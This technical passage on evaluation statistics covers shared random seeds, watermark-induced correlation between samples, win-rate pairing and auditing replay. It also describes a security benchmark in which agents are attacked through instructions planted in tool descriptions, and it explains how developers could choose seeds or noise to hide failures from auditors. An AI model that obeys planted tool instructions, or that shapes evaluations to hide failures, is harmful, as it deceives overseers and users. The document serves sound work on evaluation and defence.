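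Sharing random numbers between models helps less with long responses than with one-letter answers, because the two texts diverge at the first token on which the models differ, and from then on the shared numbers act on different probabilities. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with three later stages of its training, using a judge model's scores on open-ended responses of up to 768 tokens. Sharing the noise for each token reduced the standard error to between 83% and 88% of its value with independent sampling, so the same precision would need 23% to 32% fewer responses.

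Zhang and colleagues did better by coupling whole responses. Their method draws a response from the original model and reuses it for the retrained model if the retrained model is at least as likely to produce it. Otherwise, the method reuses the response with a probability equal to the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the response is rejected, the method draws a replacement from the responses that became more likely after retraining. Each model's responses still follow its own distribution, but the two responses are identical as often as possible. This reduced the standard error to between 72% and 77%. It also reduces the number of responses to judge, because the score difference between identical responses is always zero. However, the method requires the probability of each complete response.

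In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls a fixed seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. Wang instead recommends testing both models on the same questions and averaging several responses to each. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result if the analysis ignores which problem each score came from. Pairing the scores by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The savings for similar models show that Wang's objection is too strong, but averaging works for any pair of models, so it is the safer choice when an evaluator does not know how similar they are.

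### Win rates depend on the pairing

Shared random numbers don't change the average difference between two scores, but they can change a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's response to the other's. In the retraining example, suppose the judge prefers refusals. With separate random numbers, the new model wins 0.05 × 0.97 = 4.85% of comparisons and the old one wins 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85%. With shared numbers, the new model wins 2% and the old one never wins.

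Sampling the two models with separate random numbers measures how often a user of one gets a better response than a user of the other, while sampling them with shared numbers measures how often retraining changes the result of the same draw. If an evaluator used the shared run to report that the old model is never safer, the report would mislead users, because their random numbers are independent.

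With three models, even the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one preferred answer:

| Model | Chance of preferred answer, first prompt | Second prompt | Average win rate, separate numbers | Average win rate, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.45% (third) | 5.25% (first) |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.68% (second) | 2.25% (third) |
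| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.23% (first) | 3.00% (second) |

These values are exact, so collecting more responses would not resolve the conflict, which comes from how ties are counted. Wins minus losses are the same under both methods, but shared random numbers turn many wins and losses into ties. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models 1, 3, 2, which is also their order by average chance of giving the preferred answer.

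An experiment with six Llama models, 500 questions from chatbot users and GPT-4o as the judge gave a similar result. The original 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a version compressed to 8 bits when the models used separate random numbers, but ranked first alone when they shared them.

Counting ties as half a win does not always help. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that prefers response X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Two identical models give each response a third of the time. If the evaluator always pairs the first model's X with the second model's Y, its Y with Z and its Z with X, the first model wins every comparison. The reverse pairing makes it lose every one, and using the same seeds for both models would produce only ties. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how the responses were paired. A failure rate avoids this problem because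 it is calculated for each model separately.

### Similar answers to different prompts

Shared noise can also make one model respond more consistently to different prompts. For example, customers who ask the same question in different words may want the same answer. *Waste Not, Want Not* (de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) develops a version of Gumbel-max sampling for this purpose. The method starts every response with the same set of noise values, one for each token in the vocabulary, and recycles them throughout the response.

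After each step, the chosen token gets a new ξ from a prepared list. The other tokens keep theirs with a correction, because a token that lost cannot have had a very high ξ. Suppose a losing token had a ξ of 0.6 and would have won with anything above 0.8. Given that it lost, its ξ was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 (which gives 0.75) makes it equivalent to a new draw between 0 and 1. Each response on its own therefore follows the model's distribution. But a token with a high ξ tends to keep a high ξ until the model uses that token, so different responses favour the same words, even at different positions.

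Recycling noise raised the similarity score between responses to pairs of reworded questions from 72.0 to 80.9 for Mistral-7B. The score rose only from 85.6 to 87.4 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose responses were already similar. Responses to unrelated questions also became more uniform in style. Mistral's responses to two different coding questions matched in whether they began directly with code 50% of the time with independent noise and 73% with shared noise.

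That consistency means each response gives evaluators less new information. An increase from 50% to 73% implies a correlation of 0.23/0.50 = 0.46, so responses to all 20 coding questions under one set of noise provide about as much information about this habit as two independent responses. De Mijolla and colleagues measured the habit using 100 separate sets of noise. They acknowledge that their sampler always gives identical prompts identical responses.

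They also suggest that developers could tune the noise to build stronger safeguards. If a developer chose noise that produced few harmful responses, a failure probability measured with fresh randomness would no longer apply to the product. Evaluators would have to test the product with the chosen noise, on prompts the developer had not used to select that noise.

### Spreading responses out on purpose

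An earlier example spread the first random numbers of 100 responses evenly between 0 and 1. *Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) extends this to complete responses. Each possible response occupies a part of the range as wide as its probability, so a single number determines the whole text. The method spaces these numbers evenly, then shifts them all by the same random amount. Each response still has the right probability, so the estimated failure rate is correct on average.

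In tests on translation and summarisation, arithmetic sampling halved the standard deviation of estimated quality at about 16 samples. Independent sampling would need four times as many samples to halve it. More varied reasoning can also help voting. *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) reports that arithmetic sampling raised self-consistency accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 5 points.

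The method helps safety evaluators mainly because it is less likely than independent sampling to miss an uncommon opening. With N responses, it spaces its numbers 1/(N + 1) apart, which leaves one gap of twice that width. A hundred responses are therefore certain to include any opening with a probability above 2/101, or about 2%. (Vilnis and colleagues state a threshold of 1/(N + 1), but an opening just above that can fall into the gap and be missed.) An opening with a probability of 1% appears in 99% of runs, compared with 63% for independent samples. The advantage shrinks if the harmful responses begin in many different ways, because they occupy many tiny parts of the range.

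All the responses share one random shift, so an evaluator needs several runs with different shifts to calculate a standard error. As in the earlier example, the measured pass@k is also higher than it would be for ordinary users.

Other methods change the distribution. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) adjusts token probabilities so that good options are more likely to appear at least once in K samples. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) draws a pool of candidates and selects a set of likely responses that differ in meaning. On GSM8K, this increased variety and changed pass@K by at most 0.01. As with removing duplicates, the share of harmful responses in the selected set does not estimate p.

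### What an auditor gains from replay

Deterministic software lets someone else repeat a run exactly. After an incident, an investigator can regenerate the harmful response if the operator recorded the full prompt, the model version, the sampler settings, the seed and the results of any outside tools. The investigator can then remove one document from the prompt, keep the random numbers the same and see whether the harmful step disappears. This comparison applies common random numbers to a single pair of runs, so it shows the document's effect for only one seed. The investigator would need many seeds to estimate how much the document changes the probability of failure.

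Replay also suits regression tests, in which developers rerun saved cases after changing the software. If the change should not affect the output, any difference points to a bug. After retraining, however, passing a replay is weak evidence that a failure has become less likely. If a failure with a probability of 1% occurred with one seed, the retrained model may fail just as often but phrase an early sentence differently. The replay is then a new draw, which passes 99% of the time. Showing that the failure probability is now below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with new seeds and no failures.

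An auditor can also check whether published responses came from the stated model, because batch-invariant inference makes it possible to reproduce them exactly. If a developer had altered 5% of 1,000 responses, recomputing 60 randomly chosen responses would expose at least one altered response with a probability of about 95%.

Recomputing the responses does not reveal whether the developer selected the seeds, and selection can hide even a common failure. If each response has a 5% chance of failing, a run of 100 independent responses contains no failures only 0.6% of the time. But a developer who tried 500 such runs would have about a 95% chance of finding one with no failures, and recomputing that run would reproduce the same responses. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the seeds.

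### Does deterministic inference hide risk?

Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default for running or evaluating language models. They accept that it is indispensable for debugging and regression tests, but they consider distributional reproducibility and semantic stability more important. Distributional reproducibility means repeated runs produce the same mix of responses, even if individual responses differ. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same when the wording changes.

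They are right that a single greedy response hides rare failures, as the earlier comparisons with repeated sampling showed. But their experiments do not show that exact reproducibility causes the problem. One experiment tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks and measured how much accuracy each model kept when the questions were reworded or otherwise altered. Claude kept 85% to 91% of its accuracy in the "stochastic" condition and 79% to 82% in the "deterministic" one. The deterministic condition used one greedy response, while the stochastic one took a majority vote over ten responses at temperature 0.7.

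The comparison therefore changes both the decoding rule and the number of responses. A deterministic server given ten different seeds at temperature 0.7 could reproduce the same ten responses on every run, and voting over them would help just as much. The experiment supports sampling more than once, which evaluators can do while recording every seed.

The table separates the two properties for 1,000 responses to one prompt, assuming the software produces identical output when run again with the same seed.

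| How the responses get their random numbers | Can an auditor replay them? | Do they estimate the failure probability? |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | Yes | No |
| One seed, reset before each response | Yes | No, they amount to one draw |
| 1,000 different seeds, recorded | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 different seeds, not recorded | No | Yes |

Recording different seeds also provides the distributional reproducibility that Joshi and colleagues want, because a second evaluator can check whether 1,000 new seeds give a similar failure rate.

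The warning still matters in practice because some deterministic modes, such as verl's, reuse seeds by default. An evaluator who wants separate draws has to change how the software assigns seeds.

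## Testing for hidden correlation and repairing the design

An evaluator who cannot tell from the documentation whether responses share random numbers can look for signs of sharing in the transcripts. Counting identical responses takes minutes and reveals most reused seeds. Comparing the responses with the model's token probabilities reveals subtler sharing. Repeating the evaluation under several seeds or keys takes the most work, but it also measures how much the sharing reduces precision.

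### Counting duplicates

Identical responses suggest hidden correlation only if independent responses would have differed. If a model uses the same wording for 60% of its refusals, at least 36% of pairs of refusals will match even with fresh randomness. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) therefore use the prompt "This is the story of", which invites varied responses. They discard short responses and count the distinct texts among the rest.

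With fresh randomness, practically every story is different. If the sampler instead picks one of L seeds at random for each response, n responses contain on average

L × [1 − (1 − 1/L)^n]

distinct texts. For 100 responses, that is 10 distinct texts with ten seeds, about 43 with 50 seeds and about 95 with 1,000. An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse, so 95 distinct stories out of 100 suggest a pool of roughly 1,000 seeds.

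Rounding can hide a reused seed, so the evaluator should also check where each pair of stories first differs. Suppose two independent stories have a 30% chance of agreeing on each new token. The chance that they share their first ten tokens is then 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Even among the 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 stories, one pair that shares its first ten tokens would be surprising.

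Finding few identical responses does not rule out correlation, because responses can differ in wording and still share the random number that determines the answer. Guo and colleagues tested a Gumbel-max watermark that samples the first four tokens of each response with true randomness. When five models answered general-knowledge questions in plain text, only 15.5% of requests returned ten identical responses. But across plain text and JSON, the watermark raised agreement on the answer 61% of the way from its ordinary level to complete agreement.

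### Comparing responses with token probabilities

If the system reports token probabilities, the evaluator can predict how often independent responses would agree. The first token is the easiest to check, because its probabilities are the same for every response to a given prompt.

Suppose a judge model answers "safe" with probability 80% and "unsafe" with probability 20%. Two independent verdicts agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 98 of 100 verdicts are "safe", about 96% of the pairs agree. Agreement then exceeds the independent rate by 0.96 − 0.68, out of a possible 1 − 0.68. The ratio, (0.96 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.88, estimates the correlation between samples, by the agreement formula from the section on context-seeded sampling. The estimate is rough because it uses a single decision under a single key, so the evaluator should average it over many prompts.

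Agreement between responses can mislead as the only test when the sampler keeps some true randomness. Suppose a token has a probability of 90%, and one tournament layer under the current key favours the only other possible token. The first token's probability falls to 0.9² = 81%, and the chance that two responses agree falls from 82% to 69%. An evaluator who looked only for excess agreement would miss that every response shares the same tournament scores.

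Comparing the frequencies themselves avoids this problem. If 100 verdicts were independent, the number of "safe" ones would average 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so 98 is far too many. In the tournament example, the expected count is 90 with a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 81 is also suspicious.

The same comparison works when each response contains reasoning before its verdict. The evaluator records the probability of "unsafe" at the point where each response gives its verdict, then adds these probabilities to get the expected number of "unsafe" verdicts. Some systems report probabilities from before temperature and cut-offs are applied, so the evaluator has to apply those settings before adding the probabilities.

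### Splitting the variance between keys

The evaluator can measure the loss of precision by repeating the test under several seeds or keys and comparing the failure rates. Suppose a team samples one prompt 50 times under each of 20 keys and finds 40 failures in the 1,000 responses, a failure rate of 4%. Ten keys produce no failures, four produce one each and two produce two each. The remaining four produce 5, 6, 9 and 12 failures. The variance of the 20 failure rates is 0.0046.

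1. If all the responses were independent, the rate for each key would have a variance of 0.04 × 0.96/50 ≈ 0.00077.
2. The observed variance is 0.0046/0.00077 ≈ 6 times as large. This ratio is the design effect.
3. The design effect for 50 responses is 1 + 49ρ, so ρ ≈ 5/49 ≈ 0.10.
4. The effective sample size is 1,000/6 ≈ 167.

Most of the observed variance, about 0.0039, reflects real differences between keys. The other 0.0007 is the sampling noise that remains with 50 responses per key. The confidence interval therefore has to be calculated from the 20 per-key rates. The standard error of their mean is √(0.0046/20) ≈ 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 7.2%. Treating the 1,000 responses as independent would give a narrower interval, 2.8% to 5.2%.

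To check whether chance explains the differences, the team can shuffle the 1,000 outcomes among the 20 keys many times. If almost no shuffle gives a variance as large as 0.0046, the responses are correlated. The size of the correlation is harder to estimate. With 20 keys, the 95% interval for the design effect would be about 3.5 to 13 even if the rates followed a bell curve, and these rates are heavily skewed.

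Once the team knows that keys matter, it should use more keys and fewer responses per key. With ρ = 0.10, five responses under each of 200 keys would provide about as much information as 710 independent responses, while one response under each of 1,000 keys would provide as much as 1,000.

If there are no failures, there is no variance to split, but the team can apply the same calculation to something more common, such as whether a response opens with an apology. A strong correlation in the openings shows that the responses share random numbers, although the correlation for failures may be different.

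For an evaluation with many prompts, each repetition should run the whole set of prompts under one key and produce one overall failure rate. The spread of these rates then includes the effect of random numbers shared across prompts. Comparing responses to a single prompt would not show this effect.

### When the test software supplies the randomness

Shared random state can also exist outside the sampler. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, traced verdicts in a security benchmark to the hash seed of the Python interpreter that runs the benchmark. Most evaluators never set this seed.

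The benchmark, Agent Security Bench, has 400 cases. In each one, an AI agent has two harmless tools and an attacker's tool with an instruction planted in its description. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. The agents used greedy decoding on a server that handled one request at a time, so the sampler added no randomness.

For each of seven agents, two runs with the same hash seed on the same server gave the same verdict in every case. Between runs with different seeds, Llama-3.1-8B changed 14.2% of its verdicts on average and up to 17.0%. The overall attack success rate changed much less, because some attacks started to succeed while others stopped. Across five seeds, the rate varied by only 5.0 percentage points, although 27.2% of the cases changed verdict at least once. Gemma-3-27B changed 7.0% of its verdicts between two seeds that gave the same success rate, 8.2%.

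The cause was a line of code that collected the tool names in a Python set. Python orders a set by hashing its items, and by default it uses a new hash seed each time it starts. The seed therefore determined whether the agent saw the attacker's tool first, second or last. Bounite and Iklassov compared 20,770 pairs of runs of the same case under different seeds. The verdict changed in 1,313 pairs, none of which were among the 5,439 where both seeds gave the same tool order.

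Perfect reproducibility therefore did not make the result representative. Fixing the hash seed repeats one arrangement of the tools but doesn't test the others. Sorting the tools by name is just as reproducible and turned out worse. The attackers' tool names all start with a capital letter, which puts them first in a standard sort. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 48.2% with sorted tools and 29.5% with the order reversed.

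Bounite and Iklassov replaced the set with a shuffle computed from a recorded key, which gives each case its own tool order. After that, changing the hash seed did not change any agent's verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate averaged 38.1% over twelve shuffle keys. Sorting the tools would have given the same rate every time, ten points above that average.

The shuffle also removed a correlation between cases. One hash seed affects every set in the program, so it can shift the results of many cases in the same direction. Averaged over the seven agents, the variance of the success rate between seeds was 1.7 times what independent cases would give. With 400 cases, an average correlation below 0.002 is enough to produce this ratio. With a separate shuffle for each case, the ratio was 0.9 for the three agents tested.

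Such differences can change the conclusion about a defence. One defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered the measured success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points under one hash seed and 1.8 under another. Bounite and Iklassov then applied the common random numbers method described earlier, running the agent with and without the defence under the same eight new shuffle keys. The success rate fell under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average. Each run took 0.5 to 2.4 hours of processor time depending on the agent, so a comparison of 16 runs takes 8 to 38 hours.

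These results come from a server whose outputs are exactly reproducible. On commercial APIs, rerunning the benchmark with identical settings changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test with identical settings before changing the seed, and attribute to the seed only differences larger than the variation between those reruns.

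### What each remedy restores and costs

With an ordinary sampler, using a different seed for each response and recording it fixes the problem and adds no overhead. Separate runs also need explicit seeds because vLLM has a default seed.

Changing the seed has much less effect under a Gumbel-max watermark with one key, but an evaluator who runs the model can turn the watermark off. According to Guo and colleagues, vLLM lets individual requests opt out of the watermark even when the operator has enabled it. If the watermark is weakly distortion-free, the failure rate measured without it equals the watermarked system's failure rate averaged over keys, but it does not show how the system behaves under the key now in use.

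Other remedies keep the watermark but stop responses from sharing random numbers, which makes the watermark harder to detect. The table gives results from Guo and colleagues for ten responses per request. The middle column shows the share of the gap between ordinary and complete agreement that the watermark closed on general-knowledge questions, averaged over five models. The last column shows the share of Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics responses in JSON that a detector recognised as watermarked when its threshold was set to flag 1% of unwatermarked responses.

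| Watermark | Extra agreement | Responses detected |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 85% | 51.6% |
| Random key from a pool of 16 | 5% | 29.1% |
| Different key for each of the ten responses | None | 33.1% |
| One key with a history of used contexts | None | 28.6% |
| SOLO | None | 37.1% |

Giving each response its own key weakens detection because the detector has to test every key. The history approach uses only one key. The server records which contexts the responses to a request have already used, and when another response reaches one of them, the server samples the next token with true randomness. Responses to the same prompt share many phrases, so only 53% of the tokens the detector scores carry the watermark.

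SOLO, the method Guo and colleagues propose, also keeps a history but makes the contexts more distinctive by combining the last two tokens with two selected from further back in the response. Different responses are then less likely to reach the same context, and 68% of the scored tokens carry the watermark.

Weaker detection matters to a provider that wants to recognise its text on the internet, but not in an internal safety test, where nobody needs to detect the transcripts. A developer can therefore test the deployed watermark with a new random key for every response. This also tests the watermarking code, including any looping it causes, which switching the watermark off would not do.

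An outside customer should check how far these guarantees extend. The history in the experiment covers one request, so it protects an evaluator who asks for 100 responses in one request but not one who sends the prompt 100 times. The different keys have a similar limit. The first response to each request in the experiment always used the first key, so 100 separate requests for one response would all have used the same key. A single request for 100 responses would have used each of the ten keys ten times. If a template fixes the context at the decision, those 100 responses provide only about as much information as ten independent ones.

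Gloaguen and colleagues consider a provider that keeps one history for all requests and one that keeps a separate history for each customer. In both cases, they assume that the provider clears the history after a set number of responses. If the key stays the same, the same contexts would then produce the same random numbers again, so an evaluation that starts before the history is cleared and continues afterwards could include repeated draws.

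Two-key routing, which Sander and colleagues proposed and vLLM includes, removes only part of the coupling. It leaves 82% at vLLM's default setting and 50% at best, when the sampler uses both keys equally often. On Qwen2.5-7B's short answers to general-knowledge questions, the default watermark reduced the vote share's AUROC from 83% to 50%. Two-key routing raised it to 69% at the default setting and to 76% with equal use of both keys.

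Coupling can also vary with the subject. To save time, some servers have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model accepts or replaces. Sander and colleagues' design uses one key for drafted tokens and the other for replacements. If the large model accepts 70% of the drafts, the coupling is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, but if it accepts 95%, the coupling is about 90%. Repeated samples would therefore be more strongly correlated on text that the small model predicts easily, which may include stock refusals.

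Adding a random string to each prompt restores even less. In the same short-answer test, it raised the AUROC from 50% to 62% and reduced the share of questions with ten identical answers from almost 100% to 81%.

### Testing a closed model from outside

An outside evaluator of a closed model usually can't change the key, but may be able to choose a service without a watermark, such as OpenAI's API in its default state. If the watermark is always on, the evaluator can use the story test to check whether whole responses repeat.

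A second test checks whether the text just before a choice affects it more than it should. Gloaguen and colleagues ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought" with a random word from a list of fruits, but put a row of digits before the missing word. They then vary both the verb and the digits. Without a watermark, the digits should have little effect on which fruit the model picks. With a green-red list watermark, changing the digits can greatly change the choice, and the effect is similar whatever the verb. The test also detected some distortion-free watermarks when they kept no history of used contexts.

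The original test repeats one digit, which would hide a watermark like vLLM's or SynthID-Text. These samplers switch to true randomness when a context recurs within a response, and a row of eight sevens contains the same four-token context several times. A row of different digits avoids this. The evaluator can also change one digit at a time to estimate the context length. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* describes the context as the four previous words, but Anthropic has said only "a few".

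For the six older Claude models whose watermark, according to Anthropic, may be unreliable at non-default temperatures, an evaluator could also sample a prompt 100 times at the default temperature and 100 times at a temperature 1% lower. The 1% change hardly affects the model's probabilities, so a clear difference in how often the responses agree would suggest that the sampler caused it. Finding no difference would prove little, because the watermark might be on in both runs.

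If the responses do share random numbers, the evaluator can try to vary the context within the response itself. The prompt can tell the model to write a code immediately before its decision, with a different code in each request. If the sampler computes its numbers from the last four response tokens, it uses different numbers for the decisions in "7K2Q: approve" and "M94X: approve". In a JSON response with separate fields for the code and the decision, the punctuation and field name between them may take up all four tokens, so the code would not affect the numbers used for the decision.

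Requiring a model to start its response with a code changes the task, however. The model may refuse more or less often than usual, because the code comes where a refusal would normally begin. The evaluator should check this effect on an open model with fresh randomness before applying the result to ordinary use.

Rewording the prompt changes the measured quantity even more. Suppose a prompt fails 1% of the time, and an evaluator tries 100 rewordings once each. Ninety of the rewordings also fail 1% of the time, but ten fail 21% of the time. With fresh randomness for each sample, the expected failure rate is 3%. This is correct for users who choose among these wordings at random, but three times too high for users who send the original prompt. Someone who repeats the original 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, compared with 96% for someone who tries each rewording once.

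Rewording a prompt also does not guarantee fresh random numbers. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the sampler, the evaluator can send the same set of rewordings on many days. If one wording fails day after day, the wording is probably the cause. If many wordings start or stop failing on the same day, the cause may be a new key, or the provider may have changed the model.

Similar results every day do not show that the responses are independent, because the provider may have used the same key throughout. If so, the results apply only to that key. To get the average over keys, the evaluator needs the provider either to run the test under many keys or to give access to the model without the watermark.

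### What a report should state

A reader needs to know where the random numbers used for sampling came from to judge how strong the responses are as evidence. The table shows how a team could report the example with 20 keys.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampler | vLLM 0.30, temperature 1, no top-k or nucleus cut-off |
| Seeds | A different one for each response, all published |
| Watermark and keys | Gumbel-max with four-token contexts; 20 random keys, 50 responses each |
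| Match with deployment | Same model and sampler, but the product uses one key, which the test did not include |
| Result | 40 failures in 1,000 responses to one prompt (4.0%) |
| 95% interval | 0.8% to 7.2%, computed from the 20 rates |
| Design effect | About 6, or 167 effective samples |
| Requests without a response | 12, repeated with the same seeds and keys |

When computing the interval, the evaluator should treat all responses that could share random numbers as one unit. In the example, that unit is the key. If every response had its own key but the team had tested many prompts to estimate an average over prompts, the unit would be the prompt. An evaluator who does not know how the provider assigns keys should say so instead of reporting an interval that assumes independence.

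Reports should count failed requests separately, because test software can score them as safe behaviour. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. Reports should also identify the server, because results can vary between copies of the same server program. In a different benchmark, two copies with identical settings and the same seed differed on 116 of 397 verdicts.

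If a team publishes its seeds only after a test, readers cannot tell whether it chose them fairly. Bounite and Iklassov suggest committing to the seeds in advance. The team publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the seeds with its planned analysis, then reveals the seeds with the results. Anyone can then check that the seeds match the fingerprint. But a team could publish several fingerprints and report only the best run, so readers also need a record of every test the team registered. If the seeds come from a public source of random numbers at a time fixed beforehand, the team cannot choose them.
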